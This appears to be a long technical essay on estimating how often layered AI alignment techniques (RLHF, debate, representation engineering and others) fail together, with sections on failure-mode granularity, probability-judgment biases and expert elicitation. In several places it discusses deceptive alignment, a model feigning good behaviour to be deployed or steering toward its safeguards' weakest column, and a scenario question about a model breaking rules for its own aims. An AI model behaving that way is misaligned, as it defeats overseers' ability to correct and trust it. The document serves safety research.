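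Majority voting raises the lowest failure rate that a system can reach by adding versions. Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that go by the majority of their versions. If an input defeats more than half of all possible versions, adding versions makes such a system more likely to fail on it. In one of their examples, no number of versions could bring the failure rate below five in a million. In another, seven versions were better than any larger number. A stack of alignment techniques avoids this problem if a single working technique is enough for safety, but a panel of AI monitors that decides by majority vote does not.

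### When techniques change each other's conditions

The joint formula assumes that the probability of each condition doesn't depend on which techniques the developer uses. This is reasonable for pumps, since installing a second pump doesn't affect the weather. It may not hold for alignment techniques, because they all act on the same model and one can change the conditions that another faces.

Dung and Mai's concern that representation engineering may teach a model to deceive more effectively is an example. If it does, it would also weaken any technique that relies on people spotting deception. The effect doesn't have to be large to matter. In the RLHF example, adding a second technique cuts the failure probability from 0.125 to 0.066. But if adding it also raised the probability of the harmful condition from 0.1 to 0.19, the benefit would disappear. At 0.3, the pair would fail 19% of the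 time, more often than RLHF alone.

Nuclear analysts have run into a similar limitation. A newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examines how the failure of one human action changes the context of the actions that follow. Similarly, a grid builder could ask raters to estimate the probability of each condition with and without a given technique. This would be worth the effort mainly for techniques that train the AI model, because training can change how it behaves towards every other safeguard.

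Testing can also make techniques more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If a developer tunes every alignment technique against the same safety tests, the remaining failures will tend to be the ones those tests miss. Each technique's marginal failure probability would fall, but the probability that one technique fails given that another has failed could rise.

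The formula works least well when a misaligned system can influence which condition holds. The probability of each condition then matters much less, because the system can look for the column in which the developer's techniques are weakest. For RLHF with RLAIF, that column is evaluation difficulty, where the pair fails 64% of the time, compared with 6.6% on average. Debate with representation engineering fails only 4% of the time in its worst single column in the earlier example, but 64% of the time if the system can bring about evaluation difficulty and early deceptive alignment together.

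## How finely to split the failure modes

The capability development column in the seven-by-seven grid combines two conditions, extremely capable AI systems and sudden jumps in capability. Four techniques have a cross there, but Dung and Mai give different reasons for the crosses. RLHF and debate fail once systems are so capable that people can't judge their answers or follow their arguments. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have trouble when a new generation of AI is far ahead of the one that supplies its feedback. Dung and Mai don't think jumps matter much for RLHF, and they describe weak-to-strong generalization as an attempt to make systems of any capability safe. Because both conditions share a column, readers can't see that RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization might make up for each other's weaknesses.

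### What a coarse column hides

Suppose AI systems will either reach an extreme capability level gradually or jump suddenly to a more moderate one, with equal probability. The failure probabilities below are invented, but they loosely follow Dung and Mai's reasoning.

| Technique | Extreme level | Sudden jump | Whole column |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Debate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
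| Weak-to-strong generalization | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A builder with only the coarse column sees three techniques that each fail half the time. If their failures are independent, any two of them fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With separate columns for the two forms, the results are very different:

- RLHF with debate: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.
- RLHF with weak-to-strong generalization: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

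So RLHF with debate is more than four times as likely to fail as RLHF with weak-to-strong generalization, though the two pairs look equally safe in the coarse column. The ranking holds even if failures within each form aren't independent. RLHF and debate would still fail together 40% to 50% of the time, and RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization at most 10%. From the coarse column alone, we could say only that each pair fails together between 0% and 50% of the time.

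The error grows with the number of techniques. Ten techniques with the same weakness as RLHF would all fail together about 17% of the time, but the coarse column implies about 0.1%.

Splitting a column changes the joint failure probability only if at least two techniques in the combination have different failure rates in the two parts. If RLHF's partner failed half the time in both forms, the pair would fail together with probability 0.25 with or without the split.

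A split can also leave out a case, such as a sudden jump in AI systems to an extreme level of capability. RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization would probably both fail after such a jump. A builder who thinks the jump is likely should give it its own column.

### Counting shared crosses

The choice of columns matters even more when a grid has only ticks and crosses. A natural measure of similarity between two techniques is the number of failure modes they share divided by the number that affect at least one of them. In the seven-by-seven grid, RLHF has five crosses and representation engineering has two, both in columns where RLHF also has a cross. Their similarity is therefore 2/5, or 0.40.

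The table below shows what happens to this figure when a builder merges early deceptive alignment with dangerous generalization, or splits dangerous generalization into three columns and copies the old marks into each. A technique gets a cross in the merged column if it had one in either original column. The table also shows representation engineering's overlap with iterated amplification.

| Columns | Overlap with RLHF | Overlap with iterated amplification |
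|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |
| Two columns merged | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 1 of 2 (0.50) |
| One column split in three | 4 of 7 (0.57) | 3 of 5 (0.60) |

The overlap between RLHF and representation engineering ranges from 0.25 to 0.57, even though nobody has changed their mind about any technique. In the published grid, iterated amplification looks slightly more different from representation engineering than RLHF does, but either change reverses that order.

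The coverage rule has the same weakness. Debate and representation engineering together cover six of seven columns, but splitting dangerous generalization in three makes that six of nine.

### Weighting columns by their probability

A builder can remove this effect by weighting each column by the probability of its failure mode. Suppose each of the five failure modes that affect RLHF or representation engineering has a probability of 0.1, and no two occur together. The two that affect both add up to 0.2 and all five add up to 0.5, so the overlap is again 0.40. Splitting dangerous generalization into parts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 leaves the overlap at 0.40, because the parts still add up to 0.1. Merging dangerous generalization with early deceptive alignment also leaves it at 0.40, because the merged column has a probability of 0.2.

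The joint failure formula already includes these weights. If two techniques fail with probabilities *a* and *b* in every part of a column, the parts contribute

0.05*ab* + 0.03*ab* + 0.02*ab* = 0.1*ab*,

which is exactly what the whole column contributed. When the techniques' cell values differ between the parts, the total can change, as it did for RLHF and debate. That is a good reason for a result to change, because the split has added information about when the techniques fail.

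If early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization were merged into one column, the builder would need the probability that at least one of them occurs. This is lower than the sum of their separate probabilities because the two can occur together.

A harder problem with the weights is that splitting a condition often changes how likely people think it is, even though its actual probability should stay the same.

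### Why conditions look likelier in pieces

*Fault Trees* (1978) compared diagrams, with four to eight branches, of the reasons a car might fail to start. It found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two, while adding detail to some branches or to the whole tree had only small effects. A builder can therefore probably describe a failure mode at length under its heading without distorting the estimates much, but giving each part its own column is riskier because it could make the failure mode seem more important.

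The researchers also tested what happens when branches are missing. Some experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each of seven main branches. Others did the same with a tree that lacked three of those branches. Expertise seems to help people notice such gaps. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error, but they still moved too little of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems".

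Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Listing the ways in which H could happen usually brings more evidence to mind, so its judged probability rises. Listing the ways in which A could happen lowers it.

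Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which named three more diagnoses that the short list had left under "none of the above". On the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" added up to 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. If raters of alignment techniques behave similarly, splitting one column will also lower their estimates for the other columns.

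In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Someone building a grid would risk the same inconsistency by asking a different specialist about each condition.

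The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. In a group of 149 medical students, some estimated the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and the others estimated his chance of dying during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

Using probability words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the effect. *Medicine in words and numbers* found it in three medical cases, whether people answered on a verbal scale, a numerical scale or one that combined the two.

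One possible mechanism is that people imagine a few cases and then move their answer towards 50%, because a few cases are weak evidence. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model of this kind. Suppose a rater's answer is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. A condition with a probability of 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.34. If it is split into three parts with a probability of 0.1 each, every part gets 0.18 and the total is 0.54. Splitting a part in two adds a further 0.1 to the total. With two possibilities that cover everything, the errors cancel and the answers add up to exactly 1, which matches the students' estimates.

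The effect may already be influencing estimates of AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 categories of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Overlap between the categories explains part of this high figure, and unpacking may explain some of the rest. Asking the same experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would help show how much each contributes.

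### When more detail lowers an estimate

More detail does not always raise estimates. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students read short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others answered the same question with an example added, either plausible ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or implausible ("horses or some other types of pets").

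| Wording | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| Plausible example | 57.3 |
| Implausible example | 44.6 |

Plausible examples made almost no difference, while implausible ones lowered the estimates by about 12 points. The drop conflicts with support theory, in which extra detail can't make a hypothesis seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also point out that in a 1997 paper, Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted three times that such lists would raise estimates but observed an increase only twice.

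These experiments put the examples inside a single question, whereas splitting a column means asking a separate question about each part and adding up the answers. The doctors' estimates rose when the questions were separate, so splitting could still raise estimates despite the failed predictions. The failed predictions also mean that builders should be careful with examples in column headings, because "AI systems collude through hidden messages in images, or in some other way" may get a lower estimate than "AI systems collude", even though the two mean the same thing.

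### The pull towards equal shares

Listing conditions side by side also affects the probabilities people give them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, concluded that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. The estimates therefore depend on how the analyst divided up the possibilities.

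*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability estimate as a weighted average of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that gives every listed outcome an equal share. Suppose a rater gives the evidence a weight of 0.75 and the prior a weight of 0.25, and the evidence puts dangerous generalization at 0.1. If the list has seven mutually exclusive failure modes and "none of these", each equal share is 1/8, and the rater's estimate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.11. If the builder splits dangerous generalization into three parts, those parts make up three of the ten entries, and their estimates total 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. The split raises the weight of dangerous generalization in the joint failure formula by about 40%, although the evidence is the same.

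The pull toward equal shares can also make failure of any kind seem more likely. Splitting probability equally among seven failure modes and one entry for "none of these" gives an 87.5% chance that some failure mode holds, and with 20 failure modes the chance rises to 95%.

The effect is probably real but smaller than early experiments suggested. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003, this time with 603 Americans. About half the participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. The others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but the average answer was 32% in the first group and 27%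 in the second.

The gap was larger when participants judged a job applicant's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter. Their average estimate was 60% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 48% when it suggested ten. This task is closer to rating alignment techniques, where the rater has some relevant information but not enough to settle the question.

Two other results did not replicate. A question about share prices produced no reliable difference. In the 2003 study, 23% of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

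A builder can limit both effects by first asking raters for the probability of the broad condition, then asking them to divide that probability among its parts. The total then stays fixed however many parts there are, though raters may still lean towards equal shares.

Asking about the category first can also keep raters from answering about the whole category when they are asked about one item in it. *The category size bias* (Perfecto, Nelson and Moore, 2018) examined a claim that people think an event more likely when it belongs to a large category. In the original study, people imagined a die with one letter on each of its 26 sides. They put the chance of rolling "the consonant T" at 32% and "the vowel A" at 11%, though each is about 4%. Perfecto and colleagues found clusters of answers near 80% and 20%, the chances of rolling any consonant and any vowel, so some people had evidently answered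 about the whole category. When participants estimated the category first, the averages fell to 7.6% for T and 5.5% for A, which did not reliably differ. A rater who sees "sudden jumps" under the heading "capability development" could make the same mistake.

### What extra columns cost

A grid of seven techniques and seven failure modes has 49 cells to rate. Unless the builder assumes that techniques fail independently within each failure mode, raters must also judge how often each pair of techniques fails together in that mode. Seven techniques form 21 pairs, so seven failure modes require 147 pairwise judgments. With 20 failure modes, the grid has 140 cells and requires 420 pairwise judgments. At five minutes each, one rater needs about four hours for the original 49 cells and 35 hours for the 420 pairwise judgments.

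Conditions can also occur together, and the number of possible combinations rises from 128 with seven conditions to more than a million with 20. Splitting also leaves less evidence per cell, because an experiment that applied to one broad cell may apply to only one of the narrower cells that replace it.

Saeri and colleagues faced the same trade-off on a larger scale. They took their 24 categories from a review that documented 1,725 AI risks. A grid rating seven techniques against every risk would need 12,075 cells, compared with 168 for the 24 categories.

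A single well-chosen split can still save work. Dividing one column in two adds seven cells, while judging every pair of techniques within that column takes 21 judgments. If the split captures why techniques fail together, the pairwise judgments are unnecessary. The split also works for combinations of three or more techniques, which pairwise judgments don't cover.

### When to stop splitting

A builder should split a failure mode if at least two techniques would get different ratings on its parts and raters can tell the parts apart. Otherwise, the parts should stay together.

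Splitting capability development into extreme levels and sudden jumps passes both tests. RLHF and debate are weak at extreme levels, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are weak against sudden jumps, and raters can easily tell the two apart. Splitting emergent misalignment into accidental and deliberate cases is less useful because it would probably change only the rating for representation engineering, so a note in that cell is enough. Splitting dangerous generalization in three is useful only if someone can explain why the techniques would be rated differently on the three parts.

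The same rule shows which columns to merge. Emergent misalignment and evaluation difficulty have identical marks for all seven techniques, so counting both counts one pattern twice. They can share one set of cells until somebody finds a technique that handles them differently, but the builder should keep a separate probability for each because researchers would look for them in different ways. Early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization overlap, but they should stay separate, with a clearer boundary between them, because debate and iterated amplification have a tick under one and a cross under the other.

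When a builder splits a failure mode, raters may find the parts harder to tell apart than the builder expects. Saeri and colleagues' survey had one category for dangerous AI capabilities and another for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge that these overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to both. Before splitting a column, a builder could ask two raters to sort the same ten invented incidents into the proposed parts, and hold off if they disagree about many of them.

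Some of these choices will be debatable, so the builder should check whether the grid's conclusions hold at two levels of granularity. In the table below, the six-column version merges emergent misalignment with evaluation difficulty, and the eight-column version splits capability development.

| Result | Six columns | Eight columns |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes shared by RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, out of those affecting any of the three | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
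| Columns covered by debate with representation engineering | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Representation engineering's overlap with RLHF | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Representation engineering's overlap with iterated amplification | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In both versions, debate and representation engineering together cover every failure mode except dangerous generalization, and iterated amplification overlaps less with representation engineering than RLHF does. The ranking reversed earlier only because of a merger and a split that the rule doesn't allow.

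Dung and Mai claim that the three cheap techniques share almost all their failure modes. This is true if the grid has six columns, but not if it has eight. In the eight-column grid, RLHF could still work after a sudden jump in capability, and weak-to-strong generalization could still work at an extreme level of capability. Relying on the three techniques alone remains risky because four conditions would defeat all of them.

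## Asking experts for the cell values

Dung and Mai filled in their grid themselves, without a panel of raters. A builder who wants probabilities from several people needs an elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgments that can be compared and combined. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate the damage from cyberattacks in which criminals use language models. It runs as follows:

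1. Each expert makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts use the discussion to clarify what the question means and share evidence, and that they don't have to agree. In their worked example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average first estimate was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had answered 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

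IDEA is a variant of Delphi, an older method. The main alternatives are the Sheffield framework and Cooke's method. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for health economists, describes how these methods differ.

| Method | What happens after the first private estimates | Where the final value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | One discussion, then a second private estimate | A mathematical combination of the second estimates |
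| Delphi | Experts see a summary of the answers and estimate again, once or more | A mathematical combination of the last estimates |
| Sheffield | The group discusses its reasons for disagreeing | A judgment that the group agrees on |
| Cooke | No second round | A combination that gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers |

In the Sheffield version that European food-safety assessors used for *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the group settles on what an impartial expert would reasonably conclude after hearing everyone's views. This gives one clear value per cell but hides how far apart the raters were. Cooke's method needs test questions similar to the real ones, and few exist for conditions that no AI system has yet met. IDEA therefore seems the best fit for a grid. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a 2018 case study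 by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, found that the group's combined answers almost always beat those of individuals, and that discussion improved both the individual and the combined answers.

### Choosing the raters

Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of how well someone will estimate, so their main criterion for choosing experts is whether a person can understand the questions. They suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people with different backgrounds and specialities, though groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members.

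For the seven-by-seven grid, a panel of 14 could have two people per technique, one who has worked on it and one who has criticised it. All 14 should rate every row. The builder can then check whether the panellist who has worked on debate rates it more leniently than the others do, and whether its critic rates debate more harshly than other techniques.

Experts who agree to take part may not be typical. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), written for researchers who test treatments for rare diseases, warns that eager volunteers may hold stronger opinions about a treatment than other doctors do, and suggests recording why people decline. In alignment, people who think a technique is hopeless may not want to spend days rating it, and the panel would then have too many enthusiasts.

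Skilled forecasters without specialist knowledge could also supply estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 22 experts. Participants suggested forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists, because so few people know both AI and a particular area of risk, but doubted that forecasters could handle very technical questions. Murray and colleagues instead have forecasters probe the specialists' reasons during the discussion. A grid builder could do the same, since a good forecaster doesn't need to know how to train a model to notice that an argument supports an estimate of 40% rather than 5%.

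### Briefing and practice

Before making their first estimates, raters need a short document that defines each technique and condition. It is less clear how much evidence the document should contain. Murray and colleagues gave their experts as much context as possible, including past incidents and how often similar attacks had succeeded. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background material until the discussion, because people anchor on what they read, even irrelevant numbers.

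For a grid, it is probably better to hold back background material from the raters. Most cells have no historical failure rates to give them, and the most obvious material to share is the published grid. A rater who has just seen Dung and Mai's tick for debate under early deceptive alignment will find it hard to answer 80%. Some raters will have read the paper already, so the builder should ask who has.

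Next, the raters answer practice questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking for tomorrow's temperature at noon, which gets people used to giving ranges. A builder could add questions about AI experiments the raters haven't read, such as how many of the million test inputs in Ron and colleagues' experiment made at least two of the 48 AI-written programs fail. A rater who guesses 100, when the answer is 429, learns that shared failures were more common than they expected before rating any techniques.

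With ten such questions, about eight of a rater's 80% intervals should contain the true answer. A rater whose intervals contain only four of the true answers should widen them. The builder should keep each rater's score, because some pooling methods use these scores as weights.

### A question for one cell

The cell for debate under early deceptive alignment is worth writing out in full, because its tick is doubtful and this is the only failure mode ticked for debate but not for representation engineering.

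> **Technique.** A developer trains a language model by debate. Two copies of the model argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The developer uses no other alignment technique and does not monitor the model after release.
>
> **Capability level.** The model can complete most software tasks that would take a skilled person a week. People can still judge its arguments.
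>
> **Condition.** Before debate training starts, the model already has aims that its developer would reject, and it behaves well only so that people will deploy it. The two debaters do not collude. Assume all of this is true, even if you think it is unlikely.
>
> **Failure.** Within a year of release, the model deliberately breaks its developer's rules to pursue its own aims and causes at least $10 million in damage.
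>
> Imagine 100 developers in this situation, each with a separate model.
>
> 1. What is the lowest plausible number of developers whose models would fail?
> 2. What is the highest plausible number?
> 3. What is your best estimate?
> 4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?
> 5. What is your main reason?

The order of the numbered questions comes from Hemming and colleagues. A rater who starts with the extremes has to think of reasons why the technique might do unusually well or badly before getting attached to a best estimate. The word "plausible" discourages people from answering 0 and 100, which would be safe but useless. Asking for a number of developers is less ambiguous than asking for a probability directly.

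The fourth question lets the builder put everyone's intervals on the same scale. Suppose a rater gives a low of 10, a high of 50 and a best guess of 20, and is 60% sure. To get an 80% interval, the builder multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 20 − 10 × 80/60, or about 7, and the upper end becomes 20 + 30 × 80/60 = 60. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level, which is a reason not to ask for 80% intervals in the first place. Raters should see the stretched interval and correct it if they disagree.

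Some of the wording is debatable. A threshold of $10 million leaves out models that deceive people without doing much damage, and a year may be too short to catch a model that waits before acting. But the grid's builder has to set a threshold and a time span, or each rater will choose their own. Raters must also assume the same capability level and time span when they estimate how likely each condition is. Otherwise, the joint failure formula would combine the chance that today's models are deceptive with the chance that debate fails on much stronger ones.

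### A two-hour trial with cybersecurity experts

Vague wording caused trouble in an early test of IDEA on AI risk. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour online workshop about criminals attacking a large company. They asked experts to estimate the chance that the criminals would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a baseline chance of 25% without a model.

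The experts based their answers on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records the fastest human team's time on each. They saw five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and assumed in turn that each was the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise.

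On average, the experts thought the models of the time would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Those figures come from few people. The organisers invited 20 experts, but only seven answered every question, and two of those seven had misread what they were asked. Participants also asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Different answers would justify quite different probabilities.

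The discussion did correct at least one odd answer. On the easiest puzzle, one person started at 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that person answered 30%.

It also pushed the two discussion groups apart. The table below shows the answers for a puzzle that had taken people about four hours.

| | First estimates | Average | Second estimates | Average |
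|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Disagreement shrank within each group, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. Group A thought many criminals have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems, which a neat puzzle doesn't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

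With only five people, the difference between the groups could be chance. But if only group A had met, the organisers would have had three answers within five points of each other and no sign that other experts disagreed. Alignment researchers could easily split in the same way over whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one. A grid builder should therefore run at least two groups and let each read the other's reasons before making its second estimates.

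Some participants also felt inclined to raise their answer with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The cells of a grid have no natural order, so the builder can shuffle the techniques for each rater. Keeping each column together is probably better, so that raters assume one condition at a time instead of switching after every answer.

### Supposing that the condition holds

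Many raters will think that some of the conditions are unlikely, and people find it hard to reason fully from something they don't believe. Suppose two techniques each fail 90% of the time under a condition and 5% of the time otherwise, and the condition has a 10% chance of holding. Each technique's overall failure probability is then 13.5%. Asked how often a technique fails under the condition, a rater who only half assumes that it holds might answer 52%, midway between 90% and 13.5%. If failures are independent within the condition, these answers would put the chance of both techniques failing when it holds at 27%, instead of the correct 81%.

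This error makes shared weaknesses look smaller than they are, which is the worst kind of error for a grid to have.

Fully supposing a condition also means changing other beliefs. A rater who doubts that models could pretend to be aligned early in training probably has a view of how models acquire aims. If early deceptive alignment occurs, that view is wrong, and the rater may also be wrong to be confident that a judge would notice a dishonest debater. Before giving any numbers, raters could write two or three sentences about how the condition came about and what else would probably be true.

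The best-known dispute over this kind of reasoning in AI safety concerns Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of six stages, each conditional on all the earlier ones having happened. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith published a table of other people's figures for the same stages, including those of two of the reviewers, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. He later added figures from 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

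| Stage | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Aligning it is hard | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems cause serious harm | 65% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power to them | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
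| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Another reviewer, Nate Soares, put the total above 77%, more than three million times Thorstad's figure. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022.

The chain does at least show where reviewers disagree, which a single overall probability from each would not. Thorstad's total is about 160,000 times lower than Tarsney's, and two stages account for most of the gap: the difficulty of alignment and the loss of human power.

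In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the 5% much too low. He and others object to the method as well as the number. They call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy: people who split an outcome into many stages and multiply tend to get an answer that is too small. There are three reasons this might happen:

- People don't fully suppose the earlier stages. If three surprising things have already happened, the fourth should seem less surprising than it does today.
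- People avoid extreme probabilities. If all six stages deserve 95%, the product is 74%. If a cautious rater says 85% each time, it is 38%.
- The outcome might happen even if one of the stages doesn't.

Multiplying the stage probabilities is correct, because the probability that several things all happen equals the first probability times the second given the first, and so on. But the estimates can be wrong, and so can the claim that every stage is necessary. Carlsmith accepts both concerns but argues that a single overall estimate has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things must go wrong together. His report includes a version with fewer stages as a partial check.

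The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't improve the estimates, and the first two errors can occur in a grid. The joint failure formula multiplies the techniques' failure probabilities within each column. If three techniques each fail 95% of the time under some condition, all three fail together 86% of the time, but a cautious rater who answers 80% for each gets 51%. Such a rater will underestimate the danger in columns where every technique is likely to fail. The rater will overestimate it where every technique is likely to work, since three failure probabilities of 1% give a joint probability of one in a million, while three of 5% give about one in 8,000.

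The third problem is smaller for a grid because the formula adds up the columns, each of which is a separate route to failure. Unlisted routes still belong in the catch-all column.

### Comparing the cells with a direct estimate

Asking experts for the same probability in two ways can catch such errors. For example, an extra question in the superforecasters' survey, reproduced in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, asked whether the product of their six answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

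A grid's builder can ask each rater for a technique's marginal failure probability before showing any of its cells. Suppose a rater says that RLHF fails 15% of the time, then later gives the answers below for conditions that never occur together.

| Condition | Probability | RLHF fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Early deceptive alignment | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
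| Neither | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.26, well above 0.15. The rater should see both figures and decide which answers to change. The cells might be too high, or the conditions might have seemed more likely because the builder listed them separately. The direct estimate might also be too low, if the rater forgot about deception when making it.

If the direct estimate had been 0.05, no change to the conditions' probabilities could have made it consistent with the cells, because a marginal is an average of the cells and can't be lower than all of them. A direct estimate above the highest cell is also inconsistent, but the rater may have thought of a failure mode that the grid doesn't include, so it's worth asking about that before asking for a correction.

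Two matching figures show only that the rater is consistent, because a rater who is too optimistic about RLHF in every cell will usually be too optimistic about it overall.

### Asking how techniques fail together

Even if the cell values are accurate, techniques may fail together more often than the joint formula assumes. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A language model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at evading detection. But they also warn that modelling the dependence can add new guesses so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

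The way raters answer may also create dependence between cells. Jiang and colleagues point out that doctors who estimate the results of two treatments tend to anchor one answer on the other. A rater who has just given RLHF 60% under evaluation difficulty may likewise start from 60% for RLAIF, so similar values aren't always evidence that two techniques are similar.

If a pair is important enough to ask about directly, the builder can ask about the same 100 developers. Suppose a rater says that under evaluation difficulty, RLHF would fail for 60 of them and RLAIF for 80. The builder then asks how many of those 60 developers RLAIF would also fail for. If the failures are independent within the condition, the answer is 80% of 60, or 48. A higher number means the techniques share some further weakness.

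The answer can't be lower than 40, because only 20 developers are left for whom RLAIF would work. A rater who says 30 has contradicted their earlier answers, perhaps without noticing, and the builder can point this out immediately. Such contradictions are easy to miss if the builder asks for a correlation coefficient.

### Asking fewer questions

Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. At that rate, 49 cells would take three or four days, not counting questions about pairs or the probabilities of conditions. In the cybercrime project, Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model, and they spread the questions out so that experts could answer in their own time.

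They also didn't ask how much AI would help with steps at which criminals would succeed more than 85% of the time without it, because AI couldn't raise that figure by much. A grid builder can apply the same idea by having raters mark every cell with a tick, a cross or a question mark, using a stated threshold, and then finding out which cells could change the decision.

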